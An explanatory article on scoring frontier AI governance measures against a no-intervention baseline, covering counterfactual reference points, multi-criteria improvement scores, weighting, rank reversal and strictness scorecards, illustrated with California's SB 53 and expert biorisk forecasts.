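# Comparing AI governance measures with a no-intervention baseline

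## What a no-intervention baseline is

A no-intervention baseline is the predicted course of events if a government or company does not adopt the measure under study. Analysts compare it with the predicted course of events under the measure to estimate how much difference a law, an agreement or a voluntary commitment would make. Governments have assessed ordinary regulation this way for decades, but the practice is much less developed for artificial intelligence. Forecasters and economists have done parts of the work, but no published study appears to have completed the whole comparison for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

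Two invented rules show why the comparison matters. The strict rule requires every frontier developer to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, publish the results, and pay a heavy fine for any lapse. Every developer already runs these tests and publishes the results. The modest rule only requires a developer to tell a government office within two weeks if someone steals its model, which no developer currently does. A panel scoring both rules on their merits might give the strict rule nine out of ten and the modest rule four. These scores are absolute ratings, because the panel rates each rule by itself without predicting what would happen in its absence. An improvement score is the value of the predicted outcome with the measure minus the value of the baseline outcome. The strict rule's improvement score is close to zero, since developers would behave the same way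 without it, and the modest rule's is the value of the early warning.

Officials have made this mistake when assessing real rules. The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the quality of government impact assessments, describes an example in *Counterfactuals* (2020). A department proposed to shorten the minimum period for which employers must consult staff before collective redundancies, and assumed in its assessment that every employer consulted for only the existing minimum. But many employers already consulted for longer than the law required, and would presumably have continued to.

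California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, raises the same problem. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they test for and guard against catastrophic risks. Tran (2025) notes in *Governing Frontier AI* that these duties formalize what a few developers such as Anthropic already did voluntarily, and compel openness from companies that had lagged, such as xAI. Brookings likewise describes much of the law as codifying practices that major companies "already claim to follow". A baseline has to record what companies do, which may fall short of what they claim.

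An improvement score for SB 53 would therefore give little credit for the publishing duty at companies that already publish, and more at those that don't. It would also have to put a value on enforceability. As Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, the law sets no standards for a framework's content but requires a company to follow the framework it has written, and to publish and justify any change within thirty days. Valuing that requirement means predicting how companies would behave without the law. It is worth little if they would have kept their promises anyway, but it could be the most valuable part of the law if they would have dropped them under competitive pressure.

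### The measures in question

Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, define an AI governance proposal broadly, as any proposal to harness AI's benefits and mitigate its risks by governing how people develop or deploy it. Seven kinds of measure recur in the debate over frontier models:

- Disclosure rules make developers publish their safety policies and test results, or report accidents.
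- Outside audits give an independent body the access it needs to check a developer's safety work.
- Licensing means that a developer needs a government's permission before training or releasing certain models.
- Limits on computing power cap the amount of calculation that may go into training a model.
- Chip export controls restrict sales of advanced AI processors to buyers in particular countries.
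- A pause halts some class of AI development, either for a fixed time or until developers meet a stated condition.
- A treaty commits several states to one or more of these measures together.

The baseline depends on the measure. For disclosure requirements, it is mostly what companies would publish anyway. For chip controls, it is how many chips the buyers would otherwise have obtained and what they would have done with them. A pause requires the most ambitious prediction, because its baseline is the whole course of AI development over the period the pause would have covered.

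### Four reference points

When someone claims that a measure reduces risk, the next thing to ask is "compared with what?" People commonly run together four different answers.

Comparison with a world that lacks the AI system but is otherwise the same shows how much risk the AI adds, which analysts call marginal risk. It provides little information about any policy.

A world without any rules has the technology but none of the laws or safeguards that apply to it. This is rarely a realistic option. The RPC describes a UK case in which restrictions on night flights at three London airports were due to expire in 2014. Strictly, taking no action would have meant having no restrictions at all. The transport department instead compared its proposal with the existing regime, because a future without any limits on night flights was inconceivable.

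Business as usual keeps the technology along with existing rules and practices, and adds nothing new. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this baseline when they surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They defined it as organizations and governments continuing their existing practices but introducing no additional AI-specific mitigations. This definition leaves unclear how to treat a law that has been adopted but is not yet in force. California, for example, had adopted SB 53 by the time of the survey, but the law took effect only in January 2026, so an expert could reasonably have counted it as existing practice or as an addition. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) has EU officials include in the baseline all relevant policies that they expect to be in force by the time the new proposal takes effect.

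The next-best alternative is whatever decision-makers would choose if they dropped the measure under study, such as a weaker bill or a voluntary code. It is a suitable comparison for a legislature that has already decided to act and is choosing how.

One set of forecasts shows how much the choice of baseline can change the result. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against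 jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The table covers those safeguards as a single package, in a scenario where AI has reached the hypothetical capability. The first two reference figures come from the forecasts, and the last two are invented for illustration.

| Reference point | Yearly risk at that point | Yearly risk with the package | Reduction credited to the package |
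|---|---|---|---|
| World without the AI capability | 0.3% (forecast) | 0.4% | −0.1 points |
| World without any rules | 1.25% (forecast) | 0.4% | 0.85 points |
| Business as usual | 0.7% (invented) | 0.4% | 0.3 points |
| Next-best alternative | 0.5% (invented) | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

The package removes about two thirds of the risk compared with a world without rules, but lowers it by only a tenth of a percentage point compared with a decent alternative. Even that smaller reduction would prevent at least 100 expected deaths a year, given the size of the epidemic in question. Compared with a world without the AI capability, the package appears to do harm, but only because this comparison attributes the risk created by the AI to the package.

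The two forecast figures are imperfect stand-ins for a world without AI and a world without rules. The 0.3% is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, so it already allows for some AI progress. The 1.25% is a forecast without the added safeguards, but the experts may well have assumed that some existing laws and company practices would remain. The true gap between the two worlds could therefore be wider than the table shows.

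### Why the baseline is a path

Official guidance in several jurisdictions warns against using the present as the baseline, even though the present is at least observable. In EPA (2017), the US Environmental Protection Agency defines a baseline as the best assessment of the world absent the proposed policy. It adds that "no action" does not mean no change in current conditions, because the economy will change regardless. The RPC also distinguishes "do nothing" from the status quo. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US government's instructions for regulatory analysis, with a proposed 2023 revision. Both versions encourage agencies to forecast the world without the regulation, taking account of markets, outside conditions, other regulations and the degree of compliance with existing ones.

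The European Commission illustrates the point with a rule that makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient. If total mileage stays constant, emissions fall by about 10%. If mileage would have grown by 20% anyway, emissions end up about 8% higher than today (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). The rule still cuts emissions by 10% compared with the same future year without it, but a comparison with today would make it look like a failure.

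In AI, the equivalent of mileage is capability, which is much harder to project. Most participants in the biorisk study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert had put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.5% if AI reached that level, five times the 0.3% baseline. A baseline that projected the 0.3% risk to the end of the decade would have needed replacing almost immediately.

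New evidence can also push a baseline down. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed a different group of forecasters before and after a trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory biology. The models helped less than most forecasters had expected, and the median forecast for a similar (though slightly broader) kind of outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters were reacting to the trial's results and to one another's forecasts, so a before-and-after comparison would have been misleading if it had credited the fall to any law passed in the same months.

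Companies' conduct also changes over time. They often tighten their practices after someone else's accident, and Mercatus Center (2012) argues that the baseline should include these normal responses because they reduce both the costs and the benefits of any later rule. A well-publicized AI accident would probably have a similar effect, but nobody can predict when one will happen or how companies would react.

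It is harder to decide whether voluntary action belongs in the baseline when companies take it with regulators in mind. The RPC counts the cost of acting as a cost of regulation if businesses act only because of the threat of regulation, but it concedes that motives are often too mixed to separate. The same difficulty arises with frontier AI. Narayanan and colleagues note that OpenAI set out its approach to frontier risk in 2023 in response to a request from the UK government. Some of today's "voluntary" safety practice may therefore depend on governments' continued interest, and could fade if they lost it.

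The RPC usually assumes that business practice will stay at its current level throughout the period, unless a department has strong evidence of change. This assumption can fail even in ordinary industries. An assessment of a plan to stop employers making deductions from workers' tips appeared to assume no further change in practice. The RPC pointed out that such deductions seemed to have become much less common recently, and suggested testing other baselines. Assuming no change is a bold forecast for an industry whose safety frameworks are only a few years old, and an analyst should at least test one baseline in which the frameworks erode and another in which they improve.

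### The chance of adoption anyway

A government that rejects a measure today may adopt it later, or another government may. A realistic baseline includes these possibilities, but a strict business-as-usual baseline leaves them out because it assumes no new measures.

The package in the table brings the risk to 0.4%. Suppose, for simplicity, that without it the risk would be 1.25%. If there is a 40% chance that some other authority would impose the same package in time, the baseline risk is 40% of 0.4% plus 60% of 1.25%, or 0.91%. Adopting the package now then lowers the risk by 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.85 points if no one else would act. Timing also matters: if the other authority were certain to act in three years, adopting the package now would add only three years of protection.

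For example, in 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier AI. He then convened a group of experts, whose report shaped SB 53, the less strict law he signed a year after the veto. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out the earlier bill's annual third-party audits, shutdown requirement and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. From 2026 onward, the proper comparison for SB 1047 is therefore a California with SB 53, not a California with no frontier AI law, as an analyst might have assumed in 2024. Against that baseline, SB 1047 would still get credit for its audits, but much less for disclosure.

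The baseline for SB 53 must also allow for similar laws elsewhere. When Tran wrote about SB 53 in October 2025, a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act, was awaiting the governor's signature. It has since become law and takes effect in January 2027. Tran also noted that SB 53 lets California accept future federal rules in place of its own, and that some members of Congress wanted to bar states from regulating AI at all. A federal bar would end the law's benefits early, so the forecast with SB 53 must allow for that possibility.

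### Only one path is observed

In the trial that Parry and colleagues wrote about, the organizers randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with internet access alone or a group that also had AI models, and counted how many completed three core laboratory tasks. The completion rate was 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it, a difference well within what chance could produce. The organizers could observe both sides of the comparison because the internet-only group was a small, real version of a world without the AI system.

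Nobody can do this with a national law or a treaty. Once a law passes, researchers can't observe what would have happened without it, and when a bill fails, as SB 1047 did, they can't observe what it would have done. Comparing places that adopted a rule with places that did not helps in some fields, but it works less well for frontier AI because so few companies develop it and their conduct crosses borders. Tran expects SB 53 to influence corporate practice across the United States, since most frontier developers are based in California. If so, a state without such a law is a poor guide to what California would have looked like without one.

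One of the two paths therefore always has to be predicted, and for a measure still under debate, both do. The RPC advises departments to allow for more than one possible counterfactual, and to vary the main assumptions wherever they could affect the choice between options. For frontier AI, those assumptions could very often affect the choice.

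## How an improvement score is calculated

After predicting events with and without a measure, an analyst expresses the difference as a number. Most of the technique comes from multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods that score options on several criteria and combine the scores with explicit weights. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published the first complete account of MCDA in 1976, and analysts have since applied it to contentious decisions such as where to put nuclear waste. To calculate an improvement score, the analyst adds one step to an ordinary MCDA by also scoring the baseline and subtracting that score from the measure's.

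### The formula step by step

This example again uses the modest rule that a developer must tell a government office within two weeks if someone steals its model. The numbers that follow are invented.

The analyst first chooses criteria. This example uses two, the delay before the government learns of a theft and the yearly cost to developers. Real analyses typically use six to twenty, according to *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), by the UK's Department for Communities and Local Government.

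The next step is to predict each outcome on both paths. Suppose the government would learn of a theft after 60 days without the rule and 14 days with it, and the rule would cost developers $2 million a year.

A value function then scores how good each outcome is, usually between 0 and 100. If a delay of 100 days scores 0 and immediate notice scores 100, a straight-line value function gives 40 to the baseline and 86 to the outcome with the rule. If a cost of $10 million scores 0 and no cost scores 100, the baseline scores 100 and the rule scores 80.

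Subtracting the baseline leaves a gain of 46 on delay and a loss of 20 on cost. With weights of 0.7 for delay and 0.3 for cost, the improvement score is 0.7 × 46 − 0.3 × 20 = 26.2.

If the effects change over time, the analyst repeats this for each period, multiplies each later period's result by a discount factor and adds up the periods. In symbols:

I(a) = Σₜ δᵗ⁻¹ Σⱼ wⱼ [vⱼ(xⱼₜ(a)) − vⱼ(xⱼₜ(0))]

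Here I(a) is the improvement score of measure a, and 0 stands for the baseline. x is the outcome on criterion j in period t, v and w are that criterion's value function and weight, and δ is the discount factor per period.

Whether an analyst values outcomes before or after subtracting them matters whenever the value function is curved, as it probably should be for stolen models. A thief might copy and start using a model within weeks, so learning of the theft on day 46 instead of day 60 would achieve little, while learning at once instead of on day 14 might let the government stop the thief. Both changes save 14 days, so an analyst who subtracts first will give them the same score. Valuing each outcome first can give them different scores.

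When a prediction is uncertain, the usual approach is to value every possible outcome, multiply each value by its probability and add the products. Valuing the average outcome is a poor shortcut, because an average delay of 14 days could mean that the government learns of nine in ten thefts immediately and the tenth after 140 days.

Discounting is less common in MCDA than in cost-benefit analysis, which expresses everything in money. The Department for Communities and Local Government sees no technical obstacle to discounting in MCDA and suspects that the reasons it is rare are "more cultural than substantive". Experts could instead judge directly how much weight each future period deserves.

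### Swing weights

The weights of 0.7 for early warning and 0.3 for cost have meaning only in combination with the scales, so they don't show how important early warning and cost are in general. A swing weight reflects how much it matters to move from the worst to the best outcome among the options being compared. Someone choosing a car may care a great deal about price, but if the five cars on the shortlist differ by only £200, price should get a small weight. The Department for Communities and Local Government points out that safety can properly get a lower weight than maintenance costs if all the options are about equally safe.

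Suppose a legislature is comparing three versions of a disclosure bill. All three would leave the chance of an AI catastrophe almost unchanged, but their costs differ tenfold. Cost should get the larger weight, even if the legislators care far more about catastrophe than about money. If someone adds a pause on AI development to the list, the options' catastrophe risks vary much more widely, so the weight on catastrophe has to rise.

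These weights are usually set in a workshop. The participants agree on the criterion whose swing matters most and give it 100. For each other criterion, everyone privately writes down a number relative to that 100, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50. The people with the highest and lowest numbers explain their reasons, the group discusses them, and a smaller group close to the decision-maker settles the figure.

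Showing participants the result as a plain trade-off helps them judge their weights. In the theft example, each day of earlier warning is worth 0.7 points and each million dollars a year is worth 3 points, so one day is worth about $230,000 a year. Participants who find that absurd should change their weights.

To calculate an improvement score, the scales must include the baseline. Even in an ordinary MCDA, the Department for Communities and Local Government expects analysts to include continuing the current situation as an option and to assess it properly.

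### When adding the criteria is legitimate

A weighted sum is valid only if the criteria are preferentially independent, meaning that people can score the options on one criterion without knowing the options' scores on the others. Most diners can choose a main course without looking at the wine list, but many can't choose a wine until they know the main course, so adding a food score to a wine score would misrepresent what they want.

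Correlation between criteria is not a problem. Cars with better interiors usually cost more, but a buyer can still prefer a better interior at any price and a lower price with any interior.

An improvement score compares the sizes of gains, so it needs a fairly demanding version of this condition. Cutting the delay from 60 days to 14 has to be worth the same whether the rule costs $1 million or $9 million. It's not enough for people to prefer the shorter delay whatever the rule costs.

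Some criteria common in debates about AI fail this test. Suppose one criterion is the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilization and another is the economic growth that AI would bring in later decades. The growth has no value if the catastrophe comes first. Ignoring this dependence hardly affects the sum when the chance of catastrophe is 1%, but when it is 30%, the sum counts in full growth that has a 30% chance of never arriving.

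The analyst can fix this by merging the two criteria into one, such as expected growth after allowing for catastrophe. The analyst can also set a minimum acceptable level on one criterion and discard every option below it, which often makes the rest of the comparison independent. If neither works, the analyst has to use a more complicated formula, typically one that multiplies some scores together.

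### An example over three periods

This example compares two invented measures over three five-year periods. Without either measure, the risk is 1 point in the first period, 3 in the second and 6 in the third. Measure A, perhaps a standing audit requirement, cuts the risk by 20% and costs 0.1 points in each period. Measure B, perhaps an emergency control that applies only to much more capable systems, halves the risk in the third period and costs 0.5 points then. The points already include the weights, so a point of cost is as bad as a point of risk.

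| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Risk removed by A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Cost of A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Net gain from A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Risk removed by B | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cost of B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net gain from B | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Without discounting, B scores 2.5 points and A scores 1.7. Discounting helps A, because some of its gains come earlier. With a discount factor of δ per period, A scores 0.1 + 0.5δ + 1.1δ² and B scores 2.5δ². The two are equal when δ is 0.5, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 15% a year. B keeps its lead at the rates governments normally use, which are far lower. At 5% a year, B scores 1.53 and A scores 1.17.

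Adding up the periods is an approximation if the points are percentage chances of a disaster that can happen only once. The chance of a disaster in at least one of the three baseline periods is 9.7%, slightly less than the 10% in the table. The error would be serious at higher risks. With three periods at 30% each, the chance is about 66%, but adding them gives 90%.

### Why a common baseline leaves the ranking unchanged

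It may seem that subtracting the baseline is what separates a good ranking from a naive one. In a purely additive method, the subtraction has no effect on the ranking at all. Write S(a) for the total score of measure a before any subtraction:

S(a) = Σₜ δᵗ⁻¹ Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ(xⱼₜ(a))

A sum of differences equals the difference of the sums, so I(a) = S(a) − S(0). For any two measures a and b, it follows that:

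I(a) − I(b) = [S(a) − S(0)] − [S(b) − S(0)] = S(a) − S(b)

The baseline score S(0) cancels out. The measures keep the same order, and the gaps between them stay the same size.

In the example, adding the remaining risk and the cost over all three periods gives a burden of 8.3 points with A and 7.5 with B. B's burden is 0.8 points lower, which matches the difference between B's improvement score of 2.5 and A's of 1.7.

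This seems to conflict with the case of the strict rule, which had a high absolute rating but an improvement score close to zero. However, the panel rated the rule's content, whereas S(a) scores the predicted state of the world under the rule. If the panel had scored that predicted world, it would have found that the strict rule changed nothing and would have ranked it below the modest rule without subtracting a baseline. The two rankings differ because only one uses predictions, so a panel can get most of the benefit of a baseline by asking what each rule would change.

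### Where the baseline does matter

The proof applies only to ranking measures against one another, and only when the predicted outcomes with each measure stay fixed. In other cases, the baseline can determine the result.

The most basic decision that requires a baseline is whether to adopt any measure at all. Suppose the analyst directly predicted burdens of 8.3 points for A and 7.5 for B, and new evidence then lowers the baseline burden from 10 points to 8. B is still better than A, but A is now worse than doing nothing. A ranking without a baseline cannot show whether every measure is worse than doing nothing.

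More often, analysts estimate a measure's proportional effect, such as a 20% cut, and apply it to the baseline instead of predicting the outcome directly. Changing the baseline then also changes the outcomes with the measures, which the proof assumed to be fixed. If the risk in the example stays flat at 1 point, A removes 0.2 points per period at a cost of 0.1, for a net gain of 0.1 per period. B removes 0.5 points in the third period at a cost of 0.5, for no net gain. A is now better at any discount factor, although neither measure's percentage effect or cost has changed.

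The choice between A and B therefore depends on a forecast of risk ten to fifteen years ahead. Without discounting, and with the first two periods as before, B is better only if the baseline risk in the third period exceeds about 3.3 points. An analyst who can't choose between the rising and flat baselines can assign probabilities to them. B has the higher expected gain if the probability of the rising baseline is above about 27%. An analyst unwilling to assign probabilities could instead compare regrets, which are the losses from having picked the wrong measure for the baseline that actually occurs.

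Some measures do not reduce risk in proportion to the baseline. Before costs, a limit on computing power that held the risk at 1 point would gain nothing on the flat path, but 0, 2 and 5 points on the rising one. Each further point of baseline risk adds a full point to its gain, so a forecast of rapid AI progress strengthens the case for the limit more than the case for A or B.

Dividing the risk removed by the cost also makes the ranking depend on the baseline again. This ratio is useful to a government with a fixed budget to spread over many measures. In the original example, A removes 2.0 points of risk for 0.3 points of cost, or 6.7 per unit, while B removes 3.0 for 0.5, or 6 per unit. A has the higher ratio even though B has the larger net gain. If the total baseline risk is 9 instead of 10 and the remaining risk with each measure stays the same, A removes 1 point, or 3.3 per unit, and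 B removes 2 points, or 4 per unit, so B has the higher ratio.

Normalized scales cause a subtler problem. Analysts often set the ends of a scale at the worst and best options under consideration, so adding the baseline can widen the scale and change the ranking. Suppose that, with neither measure in place, biological risk and cyber risk both stand at 10. Licensing would lower biological risk to 4 and cyber risk to 8, and a reporting rule would lower both to 5. The weights are 0.6 for biological risk and 0.4 for cyber risk. If the scales cover only these two measures, licensing scores 100 on biological risk and 0 on cyber risk, which gives it a total of 60, and the reporting rule totals 40. If the baseline becomes the zero point, licensing totals 76 and the reporting rule 90.

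This is an example of rank reversal, in which adding, removing or replacing one option changes the order of the others. The mistake was to keep the same weights when the scales got longer. The 0.6 weight on biological risk first applied to the difference between a risk of 5 and one of 4, but in the second calculation it applied to the whole distance from 10 to 4. Expressing the same preferences on the longer scales would take a weight of about 0.84, which would put licensing ahead again, by 91 to 86. The Department for Communities and Local Government states that the choice of scale should make no difference to the ranking, which is true as long as the weights change with the scale.

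Finally, comparing improvement scores from different studies requires checking their baselines. If one study scores audits against a world without rules and another scores licensing against business as usual, the comparison favors audits by the difference between the two baselines (0.55 points in the partly invented biorisk example). An analyst who knows that difference can correct for it, but studies rarely describe their baselines well enough.

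AI developers' own risk assessments already have this problem. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers measure added risk against several reference points, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that risk across the whole industry could rise unnoticed if the reference point keeps moving. For example, if six successive models each added half a point of risk over the previous one, the total would rise by 3 points, even though each increase looked small.

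### Measures in combination

Improvement scores for separate measures don't simply add up. If two measures would each halve a risk, the second halves what the first leaves, so together they remove 75%. In general, measures that independently remove shares r₁, r₂ and so on leave (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)… of the original risk. Five measures that each remove 30% would together remove 83%, while adding their scores would give an impossible 150%.

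Even that calculation assumes that the measures act independently. If both stop the same careless attackers and miss the same careful ones, the second adds little and the total reduction may be close to 50%. Measures can also make each other more effective. An audit may be much more useful if developers also have to report accidents, because the auditors then know where to look, and the total reduction could be more than 75%.

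In the three-period example, adopting A and B together cuts the third-period risk from 6 points to 2.4. The net gain over all three periods is 3.6 points, compared with 4.2 from adding their separate scores. With B in place, A is worth 1.1 points instead of 1.7, because it then removes a fifth of a smaller risk.

A measure that has a net gain on its own can have a net loss if another measure already reduces the same risk. For example, a measure that halves a 6-point risk at a cost of 2 points has a net gain of 1 point on its own. If another measure has already halved the risk to 3 points, the first measure removes only 1.5 points and has a net loss of 0.5.

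The credit each measure gets depends on the order in which the analyst adds them. If two measures each halve a risk, the first one added removes 50% of the original risk and the second removes 25%. Averaging over both orders gives each measure 37.5%. This is a fair way to share credit but a poor guide to the effect of repealing one measure, which would double the remaining risk from 25% to 50% of the original. For a decision about a whole program, it is safer to score complete packages, though the number of packages doubles with each extra measure.

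### Sensitivity to the weights

Because weights are judgments, a score should come with a statement of how far they would have to change to alter the result. In the three-period example, suppose that critics think a point of cost matters more than a point of risk. B stays ahead until cost counts five times as much as the table assumes, at which point A and B each have a net gain of 0.5 points. Above about 6.7 times, neither measure is better than doing nothing. These thresholds are more useful to a divided committee than the scores alone, since many people who disagree about the exact weight will agree that it is less than five times the table's.

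Disagreement over weights doesn't always affect which option ranks first. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of a family choosing among seven toasters. The father worries that 15 out of 100 is too low a weight for evenness of toasting. The toaster with the highest total also has the top score for evenness, so it stays first if the extra weight for evenness comes proportionally from all the other criteria. If all of it came from adjustable slot width, a different toaster would rank first. An analyst who tests a higher weight should therefore say which criteria lose weight.

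The weights also depend on whose preferences count, which the Department for Communities and Local Government regards as an ultimately political question. Where groups can't agree, it suggests running the analysis with several sets of weights, because people who disagree about the weights may still agree on an option.

### The nearest application to AI policy

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that comes closer to the full calculation for AI than any other published work. It covers three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For each harm, the simulation uses three short stories in which the harm occurs, set in the United States about five years in the future. Members of the public had already read them and suggested measures,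 such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI.

A language model rewrote each story as if a package of these measures were in force. Another model, which the researchers had matched to human ratings, scored both versions from 1 to 5 for severity and for the number of people affected. The improvement over the baseline is the drop in these scores from the original story to the rewritten one, with a weight of 0.65 on severity and 0.35 on the number affected. The researchers then subtracted a weighted cost, based on their own expert ratings, and added a weighted measure of public support.

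The public's suggestions on political manipulation came to 31, which allow more than two billion packages. The researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly recombines and slightly alters the best packages found so far. They repeated the search with different weights, and the packages changed a great deal:

| Weight on harm reduction | Weight on cost | Weight on public support | Average number of measures | Average drop in severity |
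|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1.76 |

With equal weights, the search typically selected one cheap and popular measure. With all the weight on harm reduction, it selected about eleven, some of which the experts considered legally or technically impossible. Even with the same weights, repeated searches found different packages with similar scores. Barnett and colleagues therefore present the packages as a starting point for deliberation.

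The table also shows that three well-chosen measures achieved about 95% of the drop in severity that eleven did. Some of this is probably because the measures overlap, but some may be because the rating scale stops at 1, which limits how far severity can fall.

Barnett and colleagues put the components on a common scale by measuring how much each varied across 1,000 random packages. Equal weights therefore mean that a typical variation in cost matters as much as a typical variation in harm reduction, regardless of how much people value those variations, so they are not swing weights. Adding a few very expensive measures to the list would increase the variation in cost and so reduce the importance of each unit of cost, even though nobody had decided that cost matters less.

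The simulation leaves out several parts of the full method. It covers one date instead of several periods, so it doesn't use discounting. Its baseline is a story in which the harm definitely happens, so the scores don't reflect how likely the harm is. The ratings measure perceived harm, as the researchers acknowledge. Human raters in the larger of their two datasets hardly agreed (a reliability of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement), though in the smaller one the model's severity ratings correlated fairly closely with the human averages (0.79). Most importantly, the simulation is about media harms, not licensing, pauses or the other measures in the frontier AI debate.

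*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) is closer to that debate in subject but further from it in method. It presents an AI-powered tool that scores policies on several dimensions, so that users can see the trade-offs and check the value choices behind them. The scores are absolute ratings of how well a policy matches a set of priorities.

### Different methods, different rankings

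A weighted sum is one way to combine scores, and other methods can rank the same data differently. Suppose an audit rule scores 90 on one criterion and 30 on another, a disclosure rule scores 50 on both, and the baseline scores 20 on both. With equal weights, the audit rule averages 60 and the disclosure rule averages 50, so their average gains over the baseline are 40 and 30.

If the analyst multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which penalizes an option that does badly on either criterion, the audit rule is still slightly ahead, by 52 to 50. If the analyst subtracts the baseline before multiplying and taking the square root, the gains are 70 and 10 for the audit rule and 30 and 30 for the disclosure rule, which puts the disclosure rule ahead by 30 to 26. Subtracting a common baseline has reversed the ranking, which can't happen with a weighted sum. Anyone who multiplies scores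 therefore has to justify the zero point as well as the weights.

Evangelos Triantaphyllou and S. H. Mann examined this kind of disagreement in 1989. They compared the weighted sum, a weighted product and two versions of the analytic hierarchy process, which derives scores from judgments about pairs of options. Among other things, they tested whether the best option stayed best after they replaced a weaker option with an even weaker one. The original version of the analytic hierarchy process can fail this test because it divides each option's score by the total for all the options, so a change to one option changes the scores of the rest. They also used each method to choose the best method. When they used one method, a different one tended to rank first, and when they used that one, another ranked first.

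The methods disagree partly because they rest on different views about whether a strong result on one criterion can make up for a weak result on another. An analyst can settle that question before choosing a formula, so the disagreement is less damaging to improvement scores than it may appear. Some methods are also unsuitable for calculating these scores. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the UK's Government Analysis Function, explains that outranking methods, which suit cases where one criterion can't compensate for another, produce only an order of preference. They can't show how large an improvement is or whether it justifies its cost.

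According to the Government Analysis Function, UK policy on public spending decisions allows MCDA only for narrowing a long list of options. Departments must then compare the shortlist by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed cost-benefit analysis, decision trees, MCDA and methods for testing options across many possible futures, and judged their suitability for frontier AI "largely untested". They mainly considered developers' decisions, such as whether to release or delay a model, but legislatures also face high uncertainty and effects that are hard to measure.

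They also ask whether harms as different as cyberattack losses, deaths from a biological weapon and the erosion of public trust can share a scale, and whether one unacceptable risk should make a model's overall risk unacceptable. In a plain weighted sum it does not, because enough gains elsewhere can always offset that risk. An analyst who thinks it should can set a maximum tolerable risk and reject every option that exceeds it before calculating the sum. If this rules out the baseline, comparing a measure with the next-best one that passes is more useful than comparing it with doing nothing.

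## Ratings that use no baseline: scorecards and expert surveys

Many published comparisons of AI governance measures rate each measure without a baseline. Some analysts score the text of a law, a proposal or a company policy against a checklist. Others ask experts how good a measure is. In both cases, a high score may reflect strict wording, a practice that companies already follow, or an assumption that regulators will do their job perfectly.

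### A checklist of strictness

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) is an early and simple example. The institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause on the largest AI experiments earlier that year, published it two days before an AI safety summit in the UK. It compared 17 proposals, ranging from company policies to manifestos, on twelve yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposal requires third-party audits, sets numerical limits on risk, caps computing power, or avoids exempting open-source or military AI.

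The institute did not add up the ticks, but the totals show which proposals score well on its questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gets all twelve for his call to shut down advanced AI development. The institute's own policy and the proposal from the campaign group PauseAI each get eleven. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gets five, three of them for not exempting open-source models, language models or military AI from its commitments, which are voluntary. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* gets one, for not advocating the replacement of humanity.

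Almost every question is about how strict or broad a proposal is, so the strictest proposal was bound to rank first. No question covers cost, or whether any government would adopt the proposal and could enforce it. An improvement score for a global shutdown would depend heavily on these factors. It could be very large if every state complied, and negative if only the most careful developers stopped.

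The institute said it focused on enforceable requirements because competitive pressure would probably make voluntary guidelines insufficient. That is a plausible prediction about the no-intervention baseline, but the institute built it into the choice of questions instead of estimating it. A reader who expects voluntary commitments to hold up reasonably well therefore can't adjust the results.

### Measuring what a policy is about

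*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, by Paulo Carvão and three colleagues at Harvard, describes a tool that measures how closely a policy's text relates to five goals, called attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. It can show how much of a bill deals with a subject, which a yes-or-no question can't. Each attribute has a rubric, a list of weighted topics, and the five rubrics contain 31 topics in total. In the safety rubric, testing has a weight of 25%. Incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight have 15% each, and whistleblower protection, third-party audits and physical safety have 10% each.

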